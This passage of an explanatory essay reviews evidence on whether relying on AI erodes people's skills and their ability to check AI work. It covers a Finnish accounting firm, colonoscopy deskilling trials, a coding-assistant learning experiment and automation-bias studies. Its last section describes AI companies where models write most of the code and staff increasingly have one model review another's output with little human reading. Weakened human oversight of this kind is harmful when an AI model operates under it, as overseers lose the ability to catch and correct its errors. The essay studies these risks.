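By mid-2017, about two years after the switch, the accountants' skills were clearly improving, judging by what they told the researchers. The firm later tried again to automate some of the repetitive steps, this time making sure that the whole team understood the work. John, the accounting manager, thought that having to understand the work again might be a good "return to the roots". But in Rinta-Kahila (2024), *What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI?*, he still considers the old program highly beneficial and thinks complacency caught his team off guard.

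The firm's recovery is evidence against the strongest version of the ratchet argument, that an institution cannot take back delegated work at all. But it had a lot of help, because the vendor's staff still understood fixed-asset accounting, the chamber of commerce could teach it, and the firm had old files to copy. Some of the firm's people, such as Carol, had never lost the skill.

The vendor mattered most in the emergency. Donna, an accountant, said that without the correction the firm would have faced sanctions. If the vendor had gone out of business, the firm could probably have found experts elsewhere, because other firms still did this work and the profession expected its members to know how. That would have taken longer, and the firm might have lost clients. If every accounting firm in the country had relied on the same program for a generation, staff might have had to rebuild the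 method from the law and the old files, though the files had been enough only for the simpler cases.

An institution that depends on an AI advisor might have no knowledgeable vendor to turn to. The people who wrote the accounting program had to understand Finnish tax rules to put them into code. But a company can train a general AI system on large amounts of text without employing anyone who understands foreign policy, and such a company could not send a consultant to show the ministry how to write an assessment. The ministry would also be unlikely to want the supplier's help if it had withdrawn the advisor because it suspected the supplier of slanting its advice.

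### How far one firm can be trusted

The two publications describe the same events but differ on some points.

| | 2018 paper | 2023 article |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 18 | 25 |
| Years the program was in use | 2005–2015 ("over a decade") | 2008–2015 (seven years) |
| Staff with direct experience of the change | 3 | 4 |
| Amy's earlier skill | None; she had not done this work before the program | Experience with standard cases, but less depth than Sue |

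The later dates are probably right, since the 2023 article draws on more interviews and connects the purchase to a new main accounting system that arrived in 2008. Whether Amy had ever learned to do the work by hand matters more than the dates. If she hadn't, she never acquired the skill, rather than losing it, much like the copilots who lacked practice at flying by hand at cruise altitude. The evidence of skill atrophy would then come mainly from Sue, who had been at the firm for fifteen years, and from John, who understood the work well when the program arrived.

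Nobody tested the accountants' skills at any stage, so the evidence is what they remembered in interviews, some held as late as 2020, five years after the switch. Their recollections agreed, but colleagues who have been through a bad year together may settle on a shared version of it.

Even a skilled team would have faced some of the disruption, because the work had been a heavy burden before the program existed and the new system moved it back to spreadsheets. But a skilled team would have known that the yearly differences had to be recorded, and noticed when the new system did not record them. The missing entries are therefore better evidence of lost or missing skill than the long hours are.

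The program followed fixed rules and did not learn from data, so its lesson may be too gloomy or too hopeful when applied to current AI systems. It was almost never wrong, and users of a less reliable AI advisor might stay more alert. But a mistaken entry eventually produces two figures that don't match, while a mistaken political forecast may never come to light. AI systems can also change without their users doing anything. Joona Ruissalo, another of the researchers, told Athow that a prompt that has long produced accurate results may stop doing so when the supplier changes the underlying model. By then, the users may no longer be able to recognise the errors.

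### What happened in other organisations

The 2018 paper proposed a stronger study, which would compare similar organisations that had all used the same program, including some that had since stopped using it. Studies of whole organisations remain scarce, and some of the evidence is opinion. The BCG Henderson Institute, the research arm of Boston Consulting Group, surveyed 70 senior executives, and half said they were already seeing deskilling in their organisations. Some executives may miss deskilling, as Carol did in her own centre, and others may be using the word for any change in how people work.

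Hospitals provide better evidence, because a cyberattack can suddenly force a whole hospital to work without its computer systems. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*, a review of case studies and social media posts, describes junior doctors who had trained only on digital systems and struggled to switch to paper. In online discussions, younger nurses felt that their older colleagues, who returned to paper more easily, did not understand how distressing the attacks were. The younger staff seem never to have learned to work on paper, which suggests that a hospital's ability to fall back on it depends partly on staff who will retire.

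*A resilient workforce*, a study of the cyberattack on Ireland's health service, found that staff still maintained at least basic services while the systems were down. Disruption varied with how much each service relied on software, and acute and maternity care, which relied on it completely, were among the worst affected. Getting through an outage with a reduced service is one of the outcomes that would count against the last step of the ratchet argument.

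Neither study isolates the effect of lost skill. The hospitals lost patients' histories and laboratory systems as well as their usual way of working, and even a very skilled doctor would do worse without them. Record-keeping software also replaces paperwork more than medical judgement, so being able to work on paper doesn't show that staff could diagnose without AI. Staff may not have a fallback even for the paperwork. *When is digital documentation at its best?*, an interview study in Sweden, found that operating-theatre nurses were unsure how they would document care if their digital systems stopped working.

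The closest AI parallel to the Finnish withdrawal is a much smaller experiment with individuals. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten heavy users of AI chatbots in South Korea, six of them students, to work without chatbots for four days and keep a diary. The participants had underestimated how much time the chatbots saved them. Some accepted lower-quality work or put tasks off until the study was over, and several realised they had been handing over work central to their profession. A junior developer described himself as "a developer who can't even catch a bug". One student, who had never written code without ChatGPT, said she would not have taken part if she had had a coding assignment that week, so the study may have missed the situations in which people depend on AI most.

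Many participants had also got out of the habit of asking other people for help, because they worried about being a burden. Without AI they had to ask, and some found the answers more useful than a chatbot's. Similarly, accountants at the Finnish firm shared more information and solved problems together once the program was gone. Colleagues pass on tacit knowledge through conversations like these, so a system that makes them unnecessary could weaken an institution's expertise even if each person's skills did not decline.

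Oh and colleagues interpret the difficulties in their study as signs that people had adapted their work to a new tool, not as evidence of lost skill. But all ten participants said that using AI had held back their skills. Four days of diaries cannot settle whether they lost skill, because nobody had measured how well they worked before they had the tool or compared them with similar people who had never used it.

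## Does working with AI weaken the people who use it?

Nobody tested the Finnish accountants before their program arrived, so how much skill they lost is unknown. Loss of skill is easier to measure in colonoscopy. A doctor called an endoscopist passes a camera through the patient's large bowel to look for polyps, growths on the bowel wall, and removes any that could turn into cancer. Hospitals record what each doctor finds. Many now also have AI systems that analyse the video live and draw a box around anything resembling a polyp, so researchers can compare the same doctors' performance before the system arrives, with its help, and when they work without it again.

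The usual measure is the adenoma detection rate, the percentage of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a type of polyp that can become cancerous). Patients whose doctors have high rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. But the rate also depends on who the patients are. Older people, for example, have many more adenomas to find.

### Experienced doctors in Poland

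Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that installed an AI detection system in late 2021. The centres were in a trial that switched the AI on for some days and off for others at random, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. Looking only at colonoscopies done without AI, the researchers compared those from roughly the three months before the system arrived with those from the three months after. They left out the first 100 procedures at each centre after the change, to give the doctors time to get used to the system.

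The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years of experience. Working without AI, they found an adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the system arrived and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower.

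Lack of practice is an unlikely cause. The doctors still did almost half of their colonoscopies without AI, and three months of slightly less practice is very little after 27 years. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, doubted that a true loss of skill could happen so quickly and wondered whether the doctors had instead changed their habits.

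Budzyń and colleagues also think the problem was behaviour, and suggest that doctors who get used to AI rely on it too much and become less focused when it is off. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes moved less while a detection system was running, presumably because they were waiting for it to mark something with a box instead of searching the whole screen. Doctors may keep this habit when they work without AI.

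In a letter to the same journal, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offered a more favorable interpretation, "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably spots polyps, doctors can spend less effort scanning each image and more on other parts of the job, such as steering the camera to see the whole bowel wall. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals do nothing to preserve the skill doctors need when the AI is off. The Polish data can't show whether the doctors' effort moved elsewhere or just declined, because nobody recorded how they examined the bowel.

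If the doctors in the Polish study picked up a habit rather than losing an ability, the result is closer to complacency than to skill atrophy. A habit would probably be easier to reverse, and a few weeks of working without AI might be enough.

The drop was also uneven. The rate for the five women among the doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the fourteen men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be due to chance. The five women account for about two-thirds of the overall fall. Rates fell furthest at the two centres where they started highest. Perhaps the best detectors had the most skill to lose, but, as Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge, a group also tends to do worse after an unusually good few months.

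### What else changed that winter

On 1 January 2022, a few weeks after the system arrived, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme for the year. The four centres gave the freed appointments to patients on their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before the change to 1,382 after it, including those done with AI. Osmani suggested that the extra work, rather than the AI, might have lowered the detection rate.

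Workload may be less of a problem than it seems. The study counted only diagnostic colonoscopies, and doctors who did more of those did fewer screening examinations, so they were not necessarily busier overall. A change in the patients is a more serious concern, because people who had been on a waiting list may have differed from those the centres saw in the autumn. This is hard to check because the reason for the examination is missing from the records in 37% of cases.

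The patients did differ in ways the researchers could measure. More of the later patients were men, who tend to have more adenomas, and Budzyń and colleagues argue that this makes the fall more striking. But the later patients were also younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62. Age was by far the strongest predictor in the study, and patients over 60 had 3.6 times the odds of a detected adenoma compared with younger patients. The researchers adjusted for age only by dividing patients at 60, which would miss a shift from people in their seventies to people in their early sixties.

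Margaret Zhou, a gastroenterologist at Stanford University, reviewed the study for other doctors in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025). She thought differences between the patients probably still affected the result after the adjustments. She also pointed out that the study had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel as they withdrew the camera, which strongly affects how much they find.

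The colonoscopies that the doctors did with AI in the same months add to these doubts. The doctors found an adenoma in 25.3% of them, compared with 28.4% without AI in the autumn. A randomised trial of the same device had found that it raised detection by about 20% in relative terms, so the same doctors with similar patients should have reached about 34%. Inattentive doctors could explain the shortfall, because the system can flag only what the camera shows and the doctor still has to steer it. Patients with fewer adenomas could also explain it.

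Budzyń and colleagues went further, suggesting that earlier trials exaggerated the benefit of AI because the doctors in the comparison group had also been using AI on other days and had become worse without it. Zhou thought this was hard to support without checking the design of each trial. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Yuichi Mori described their study as "hypothesis-generating" and called for trials to determine whether the effect is real.

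### What happened when the AI went away

Mori also worked on a Norwegian trial that avoided some of these problems. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors at three clinics between November 2021 and June 2025. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. Together they did 5,013 colonoscopies. Six were experienced, with more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial, and the other seven had done between 100 and 1,000.

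The researchers used a different score, the percentage of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across. Norway's national registry uses it because doctors can estimate a polyp's size on the spot, whereas a laboratory has to confirm that a polyp is an adenoma. The researchers had expected the AI to raise the score and the gain to last after they took the AI away.

The experienced doctors hardly changed, finding a polyp of this size in 28.3% of patients before the AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. The less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI, then dropped back to 36.3%. Their patients were older by the last phase, and after the researchers adjusted for this and other differences, these doctors did no better than at the start. So the AI helped the less experienced doctors while they used it, but afterwards they were neither better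 nor worse at finding polyps than before.

A trial that finds no significant change can still miss a small one. For the experienced doctors, the data fit anything from a fall to about 23% to a rise to about 31%, so a loss nearly as large as the Polish one is just within the range. The trial also had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. The less experienced doctors might have improved without AI during the 17 months or so that passed on average between the first phase and the last. If so, their flat score would mean that they failed to learn. Pedersen and colleagues warn about this effect of time, but they also cite research in which trainees' detection rates stopped rising after about 300 colonoscopies.

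The longest study comes from a single Japanese centre, which put AI in half of its examination rooms and sent equal numbers of patients to each kind of room. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) analysed three years of results, from 2021 to 2023, and matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. The doctors, who numbered 53 according to an *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), worked in both kinds of room throughout.

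Okumura and colleagues kept a running tally of each group's results, which shows gradual drift better than comparing one average from before with one from after. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the AI was introduced kept improving even in the rooms without it. Doctors who had started below 25% showed no significant change in those rooms.

This is reassuring, but the study left out beginners, and the team included people who had developed the AI system, as the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025) noted. The matching may not have worked perfectly either. In the letter *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), Henry and East pointed out that doctors had found significantly more invasive cancers in the rooms without AI, and suggested that the boxes distract doctors with trivial polyps. In the *Reply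 to Henry and East*, Okumura's team put the numbers at 31 cancers without AI and 16 with it. They thought unmeasured differences between the patients were the likelier cause, since these cancers averaged about 2 centimetres across and a doctor should rarely need AI to see them. They also conceded that it is hard to separate the direct effects of the AI from skills the doctors picked up by using it.

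### Why the three studies disagree

| Study | Doctors | When they worked without AI | What the researchers counted | Change in unaided work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues, Poland | 19 experienced | On randomly selected days, in the first months after AI arrived | Patients with at least one adenoma | 28.4% to 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, Norway | 6 experienced | After the researchers removed the AI | Patients with a polyp of 5 mm or more | 28.3% to 27.2% (not significant) |
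| Pedersen and colleagues, Norway | 7 less experienced | After the researchers removed the AI | Patients with a polyp of 5 mm or more | 31.9% to 36.3% (not significant) |
| Okumura and colleagues, Japan | 53, no beginners | In rooms without AI, over three years | Patients with at least one adenoma | No decline; the better detectors improved |

Pedersen and colleagues think the timing explains the difference between their result and the Polish one. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so any dip in their attention could already have passed. But the Japanese doctors were also moving between rooms with and without AI, and they did not get worse over three years. Any temporary dip may be limited to the first months, when the Polish researchers took their measurements.

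Another difference between the scores could matter more: the Norwegian score excludes polyps under 5 millimetres. Most of the extra polyps that AI finds are small, and a doctor who has stopped looking carefully will probably miss the smallest ones first, so the Norwegian score would not show such a loss. The Polish figures are consistent with this. The number of advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, stayed at about 0.06 per colonoscopy, while the percentage of patients with any adenoma fell. Both studies could be right if regular use of AI makes doctors a little less alert to small polyps but no worse at finding the dangerous ones.

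The Polish centres were also the only ones with a suspended screening programme, and changes in their patients probably explain at least part of the fall. A large and lasting loss of skill would have shown up in the Japanese data. Together, the three studies suggest that experienced doctors who keep doing about half of their work unaided do not lose much skill over months or a few years.

Few organisations keep part of their work free of AI, though. The Polish trial and the Japanese centre did so because researchers needed a comparison. A hospital that simply bought the system would leave it on all the time. The foreign ministry's analysts had stopped writing their own assessments by the fourth year, so their situation is more like the Finnish accountants' than the endoscopists'.

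### Learning with an assistant

People still learning a job have less skill to lose than veterans, but they have the most to gain from practice. Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov, gastroenterologists at Sheba Medical Center in Israel, argued in their letter on the Polish study that AI might stop trainees from developing the way of searching that distinguishes the best endoscopists. Some evidence suggests the opposite.

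*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared six young endoscopists in Poland, three of whom had trained with an AI detection system. All six had to do at least 500 supervised colonoscopies to finish their training. In the first 1,000 colonoscopies that each then did alone and without AI, the three who had trained with AI found an adenoma in 35.5% of patients, against 30.3% for the others. They also found sessile lesions, which are harder to spot, more often (12.5% against 7.1%).

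The type of device and the work were the same as in the study by Budzyń and colleagues, but the result was the opposite. Orzeszko and colleagues suggest that the frequent alerts taught the trainees to examine the bowel more thoroughly. The AI-trained group did take about a minute longer over each examination, although examination times were missing for 38% of patients.

The evidence is weaker than 6,000 patients would suggest because the comparison is between doctors, and each group had only three. The doctors were also not randomly assigned to their training. Orzeszko and colleagues cite research in which trainees' detection rates ranged from 14% to 36%, so two groups of three could easily differ by 5 points even if AI had no effect. The less experienced Norwegian doctors, who had already learned the basics when the AI was introduced, kept none of their gains after it was removed.

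In a randomised trial, the AI firm Anthropic gave 52 software engineers a coding task that required them to learn a library (a collection of ready-made code) that was new to them. All of them could search the web and read the instructions, and half also had an AI assistant. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Scientific American, 2026) reported that the group with the assistant averaged 50% on a quiz about what they had learned, against 67% for the group without. The group with the assistant did particularly badly on questions that asked them to find errors in code.

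Because the researchers assigned the assistant at random, the difference is much better evidence of cause than anything in the colonoscopy studies. It is evidence of failure to learn rather than loss of skill, since none of the engineers already had the knowledge. The study covered one short task and a quiz taken straight afterwards, so it provides little evidence about what either group would remember a month later, or about engineers who work with the same library every day for a year. But the quiz questions about errors matter most for anyone whose job is to supervise AI-written code.

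Kevin Crowston, an information scientist at Syracuse University, told Scientific American that people can now perform well by "borrowing skills from the AI" without developing them. Employers will find this hard to notice, because an engineer who uses an AI assistant hands in working code and her manager has no reason to test her skills.

In the fraction experiment described earlier, people who lost their AI assistant also did worse than people who had never had one. Adults do not forget fractions in one sitting, so the cause cannot be atrophy. Part of the gap may exist because the second group had just practiced. Another part may come from effort, if people who have been getting instant answers give up sooner when they have to work them out. Both effects would be easy to reverse after an hour, but they might not be for a student who had worked that way for three years.

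### How people use the tool

AI seemed to help the trainee endoscopists and hinder the programmers, most plausibly because the two systems took over different amounts of the work. The detection system drew a box on the screen, but the trainee still had to steer the camera, inspect the bowel wall, decide whether the box was right and remove the polyp, with a supervisor beside them. When the box marked something the trainee had overlooked, they learned of it immediately. The programmers' assistant could write the code itself, so an engineer who accepted its answer skipped the part of the task that would have taught her how the library worked.

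This fits Bainbridge's claim that such knowledge develops only through use and feedback. The detection system gave its users feedback while they kept practicing, whereas the coding assistant could take away the practice.

How much the engineers learned also varied with how they used the assistant. Anthropic's researchers sorted those who had it into six patterns of use. In three of the patterns, engineers asked the assistant to explain ideas or made sure they understood the code it gave them, and they learned well. Those who left it to write or repair the code learned much less. The group had only 26 people, so each pattern describes a handful of them at most. The engineers also chose how to use the assistant, so those who learned more may simply have been more curious. To find out whether the habits themselves help, researchers would have to assign people to use the assistant in one way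 or the other.

In the Japanese study, good detectors kept improving while weaker ones did not. The editorial on it suggested that vigilance and attention to detail, which may be more common among strong detectors, affect how much a doctor learns from AI. If so, the doctors who most need AI's help learn the least from it. Sutton and colleagues' theory also predicts that a decision aid poses more risk to users with less expertise.

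It therefore matters whether the ministry's advisor criticises assessments or drafts them. A new recruit who writes an assessment and then reads the advisor's criticism is much like the trainee endoscopist. A recruit who tidies up a finished draft is closer to the engineer who lets the assistant write the code. The second arrangement is faster, and the ministry bought the advisor for its speed.

### Who gets to learn at all

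An institution can run short of future experts even if AI doesn't weaken the skills of anyone who works there. If AI does the routine tasks that junior staff used to do, employers have less reason to hire juniors, and people can't learn on the job unless someone hires them.

In an August 2026 update to their study *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the United States in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. They did not find widespread displacement of workers in general.

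Hiring cycles could also explain the gap between exposed jobs and other jobs. Many of the exposed jobs are in software and other office work, where companies hired heavily in 2021 and 2022 and then cut back as interest rates rose. Companies that need to save money often stop recruiting before they dismiss anyone, which mostly affects young people. The gap could open this way without any employer having replaced a junior with AI. If hiring cycles are the main cause, the gap should narrow when these companies expand again, whereas if AI is the main cause, it should persist and probably grow as the systems improve.

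Both an ordinary slump and a permanent drop in entry-level hiring reduce the supply of experts. Someone who doesn't get a first job at 23 will not be an experienced colleague at 35, able to check difficult work or teach new recruits. A slump leaves a few years of small cohorts, which organisations have coped with before, but a permanent drop would make every later cohort small.

Employment figures also don't measure what the remaining juniors learn. An employer who hires fewer recruits but trains them carefully could end up with more expertise than one who hires many and has them edit AI drafts. No study has yet tested a group of recruits at intervals from their first job through several years of work with AI.

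### What years of use might do

The programming and fractions experiments show that, within hours, people who let AI do a task can know less and perform worse than people who did it themselves. Over months, the evidence on experienced staff is mixed, and the best interpretation is a small loss of alertness that probably goes away. The Japanese study is the longest, at three years, and its doctors kept doing some of their work without AI throughout.

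José Daniel Sánchez, a medical researcher in Ecuador, looked for evidence of this kind across medicine in his review *Augmentation or erosion?*, updated in August 2026. The review rests mainly on nine studies. Only one of them, the Polish colonoscopy study, measured how doctors performed without AI after they had got used to it. Sánchez classed its finding as a "signal", his term for a result from a single study or a design open to other explanations. He concluded that nobody yet knows how large or lasting such effects are.

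Finding polyps is also an unusual skill because it depends mostly on looking carefully, which a doctor who has become careless can start doing again. An analyst in a ministry has to weigh conflicting reports and build an explanation, which is more like diagnosing a patient from a list of symptoms. Sánchez found just one randomised trial of AI in that kind of open-ended diagnosis. Doctors with access to the chatbot model GPT-4 scored 76% and doctors without it 74%, a difference that could be chance, while the model alone scored 92%. The trial used written cases and did not test how well doctors reason when they lose the help after having it for years. The pilots in the simulator lost more of their thinking skills than their hand skills, which is a reason to expect reasoning to fade faster than the ability to spot a polyp.

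Researchers who want to measure the effect over years need to act soon, while there are still people unaffected by AI to compare with. Budzyń and colleagues worried that AI had already affected the unaided doctors in earlier trials. Whether or not they were right about those trials, the problem will become real once every doctor has trained and worked with AI, because nobody will be left to show how doctors would perform if they had never used it. The ministry can still measure its twenty analysts' starting point, which no test could recover by the fourth year. They could write a set of assessments without help in the month before the advisor arrives, and outside experts could grade them.

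## Can people who no longer do the work still check it?

The ratchet argument assumes that analysts who stop writing assessments also lose the ability to judge them. Researchers could test this directly by planting errors in finished work and comparing how many are caught by people who do that work every week and by people who gave it up years ago. Published experiments mostly compare novices with experts who are still practising. Such comparisons can show whether experience helps people catch errors, but not how long the benefit lasts after they stop practising.

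### What a practitioner notices

Suppose the advisor concludes that the neighbour will back down over the border because its army is short of fuel and its main ally has urged restraint. Both facts are right, and the conclusion seems to follow. But the draft omits that the neighbour's president faces an election in six weeks and has promised voters the disputed valley. An analyst who has written thirty border assessments will probably notice, because she would have started with the president's position at home and will look for it. A colleague who has only ever edited drafts can confirm that the fuel figures match their source, but he can't tell from the draft that anything is missing.

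Researchers who study automation distinguish errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem the system did not flag. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises this work. Inexperienced checkers should find omissions harder to catch, because they have to supply the missing item from their own knowledge.

In Anthropic (2025), a study of the AI company's own staff, a security engineer called a solution proposed by Claude, the company's AI model, "really smart in the dangerous way". A talented junior engineer might have suggested the same thing, and seeing why it was a bad idea took experience.

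The programming trial described earlier offers some experimental support, since the engineers with an AI assistant did particularly badly at finding errors. But the trial tested newcomers to the library, and a veteran who stops writing code starts from a much better position.

### Experts, novices and wrong advice

The clearest comparison of experts and novices comes from an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez describes in his review. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust. Twelve of the other forty were wrong.

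| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the system's suggestions were right, the three groups' accuracy differed by no more than three percentage points, so a hospital that looked only at those cases would conclude that experience hardly mattered. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the least experienced, but even they gave the wrong rating more than half the time.

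The suggestions did not come from a working AI system, and a real one that was wrong in twelve cases out of forty would not stay in clinical use for long. The results could also mean either that experienced radiologists saw the right answer for themselves or that they felt freer to disagree with a machine.

General training in how AI works does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan, tested 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of such training. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into the suggestions for three of the cases. These doctors scored 73.3%, against 84.9% for the others, and the gap was 14 points after adjustment. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers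 Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of the doctors consulted the suggestions. Since some doctors never looked and half the cases had no planted errors, reading a wrong suggestion probably did more harm to a doctor's diagnosis than the average gap shows. The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether the doctors would have done better without it.

Other experiments found smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with AI. The AI improved their performance overall, but at a rate of about 7%, experts dropped a correct estimate for a wrong one from the AI. Experts with more professional experience or more confidence in their unaided estimates relied on the AI less. A time limit did not make these reversals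 more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger, which is a concern for a ministry that bought its advisor to work faster.

Artificial conditions may explain some of the difference. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) covers nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence was much weaker where experts did tasks that matched their real work. An analyst who cares about getting the border right may therefore check more carefully than a paid online worker.

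The people who gain most from AI advice also tend to be the least able to check it. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025), the AI's suggestions helped less experienced doctors but not specialists, and most of the gain disappeared when the AI's answers were biased. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often.

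*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which reports an experiment closer to the ministry's work, compared people at the United States Military Academy with the general public and found automation bias rates of 9% or lower in both groups. Everyone received a suggestion before answering, so the experiment could detect people accepting wrong advice but not people failing to notice what the advice left out. The mammogram and pathology experiments have the same limit. Researchers have done the least testing on omissions like the missing election, where experience should matter most.

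### Results that are easier to check than to produce

For some tasks, checking the work takes little of the skill needed to do it. Finding two whole numbers greater than one that multiply to 8,051 takes some work by hand, but anyone can confirm that 83 times 97 is right. A computer can check each step of a proof written in a formal language. A programmer can run someone else's code against a set of tests, and anyone can check a forecast that inflation will exceed 3% in December once the official figure is published.

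People seem to take into account how hard AI output is to check compared with doing the task themselves. *Trusting the Tool* summarises research which found that explanations reduce over-reliance on AI when checking its output is easy relative to solving the task alone. Staff in Anthropic's study had reached a similar rule on their own. One called Claude "absolutely amazing for everything where validation effort isn't large in comparison to creation effort".

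People who have the skill to check an AI's work may still not do so when it takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed data labels suggested by an AI. They corrected fewer of its mistakes when a correction took extra work.

In some tasks, people can check only part of the answer. If an AI proposes a production plan for a factory, anyone can add up the hours and materials to see whether the plan is feasible, but showing that no other plan would earn more requires an argument that most people have never learned. Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, gave students and academic staff four mathematical problems of increasing difficulty, the last of which involved linear optimisation. Accuracy fell from 95.2% on the simplest problem to 47.8% on the most complex.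 On that last problem, the share who believed they were right was 34.6 percentage points higher than the share who were. The study was small, with 21 to 36 people in each of three rounds, and had no comparison group.

People can judge work they could not do themselves, as long as they can turn to others who have the skill and some reason to point out mistakes. A judge who could not design a bridge can decide whether an engineer designed one negligently, after hearing engineers for each side attack the other's evidence. An editor sends a physics paper to physicists, and a minister can compare the foreign ministry's view with that of the defence staff. If the engineers on both sides had taken their evidence from the same AI system, the judge would learn much less from hearing them argue.

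| Task | Independent check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Solving an equation | Put the answer back into the equation | Very little |
| Proving a theorem in a formal language | A computer verifies every step | Whether the formal statement expresses what the mathematician meant |
| Writing a program | Tests, and failures in use | Faults that nobody thought to test for |
| Preparing a tax report | The tax office compares it with other figures | Errors that do not make the figures disagree |
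| Finding tumours | Laboratory tests, and how the patient fares | Growths that nobody noticed and so nobody tested |
| Forecasting a dated event | The event happens or it doesn't | Whether the forecaster was right for the right reasons |
| Advising a minister in a crisis | The facts it cites | What it leaves out, how it weighs the facts, and what another policy would have achieved |

Strategic assessment is the hardest of these tasks to check because acting on the advice often destroys the evidence of whether it was right. Suppose an advisor warns that a neighbouring country will not back down, so the minister offers a concession and the neighbour withdraws. Nobody can know whether it would have withdrawn without the concession. If the minister had ignored the warning and refused to compromise, and a war had followed, the assessment would look right, but the refusal might have caused the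 war.

The ministry can still check some of the work. If the advisor makes 200 dated forecasts a year about votes, official visits and troop movements, a clerk with no knowledge of foreign policy can record which ones came true. A good record would be a reason to trust the advisor on similar questions. It would be a much weaker reason to trust its assessment of the first border crisis in thirty years, which may be the only assessment that year that the minister's decision depends on.

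### A current case: the AI companies

AI companies delegate a large share of their technical work to their own systems. Their engineers are highly skilled, and there are good independent ways to check software, so if human checking can keep up anywhere, it should keep up at these companies.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites company figures that put AI's share of new code at 75% or more at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

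Anthropic also reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development work as of August 2026. This means that Claude completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can fill that role without understanding the result. All these figures come from the companies themselves, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who leads.

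Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. More than half thought they could "fully delegate" at most a fifth of their work, and many described checking Claude's output closely. Some worried about losing the deeper skills they needed to write and criticise code, and about becoming less able to supervise Claude. One said that when producing output is so easy, "it gets harder and harder to actually take the time to learn something". Some also had fewer chances to mentor colleagues, they said, because people took their questions to Claude instead.

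By June 2026, an employee quoted by Anthropic had not written any code for about five months. Another described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Bodkin and colleagues collected similar public remarks by OpenAI staff. The researcher Daniel Selsam wrote that human researchers were losing "the ability and the will" to take real ownership of research driven by models, and added, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Another OpenAI researcher, who posts under the name roon, said staff now had to ask one copy of the company's Astra model to read what another had produced, whereas a generation or so earlier "people were reading the code".

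These are a few striking quotations, and nobody tested whether the speakers could still find errors. Some of the remarks describe choosing not to look or not having time to, rather than being unable to judge. A much better record of what happens to checking comes from a different kind of company.

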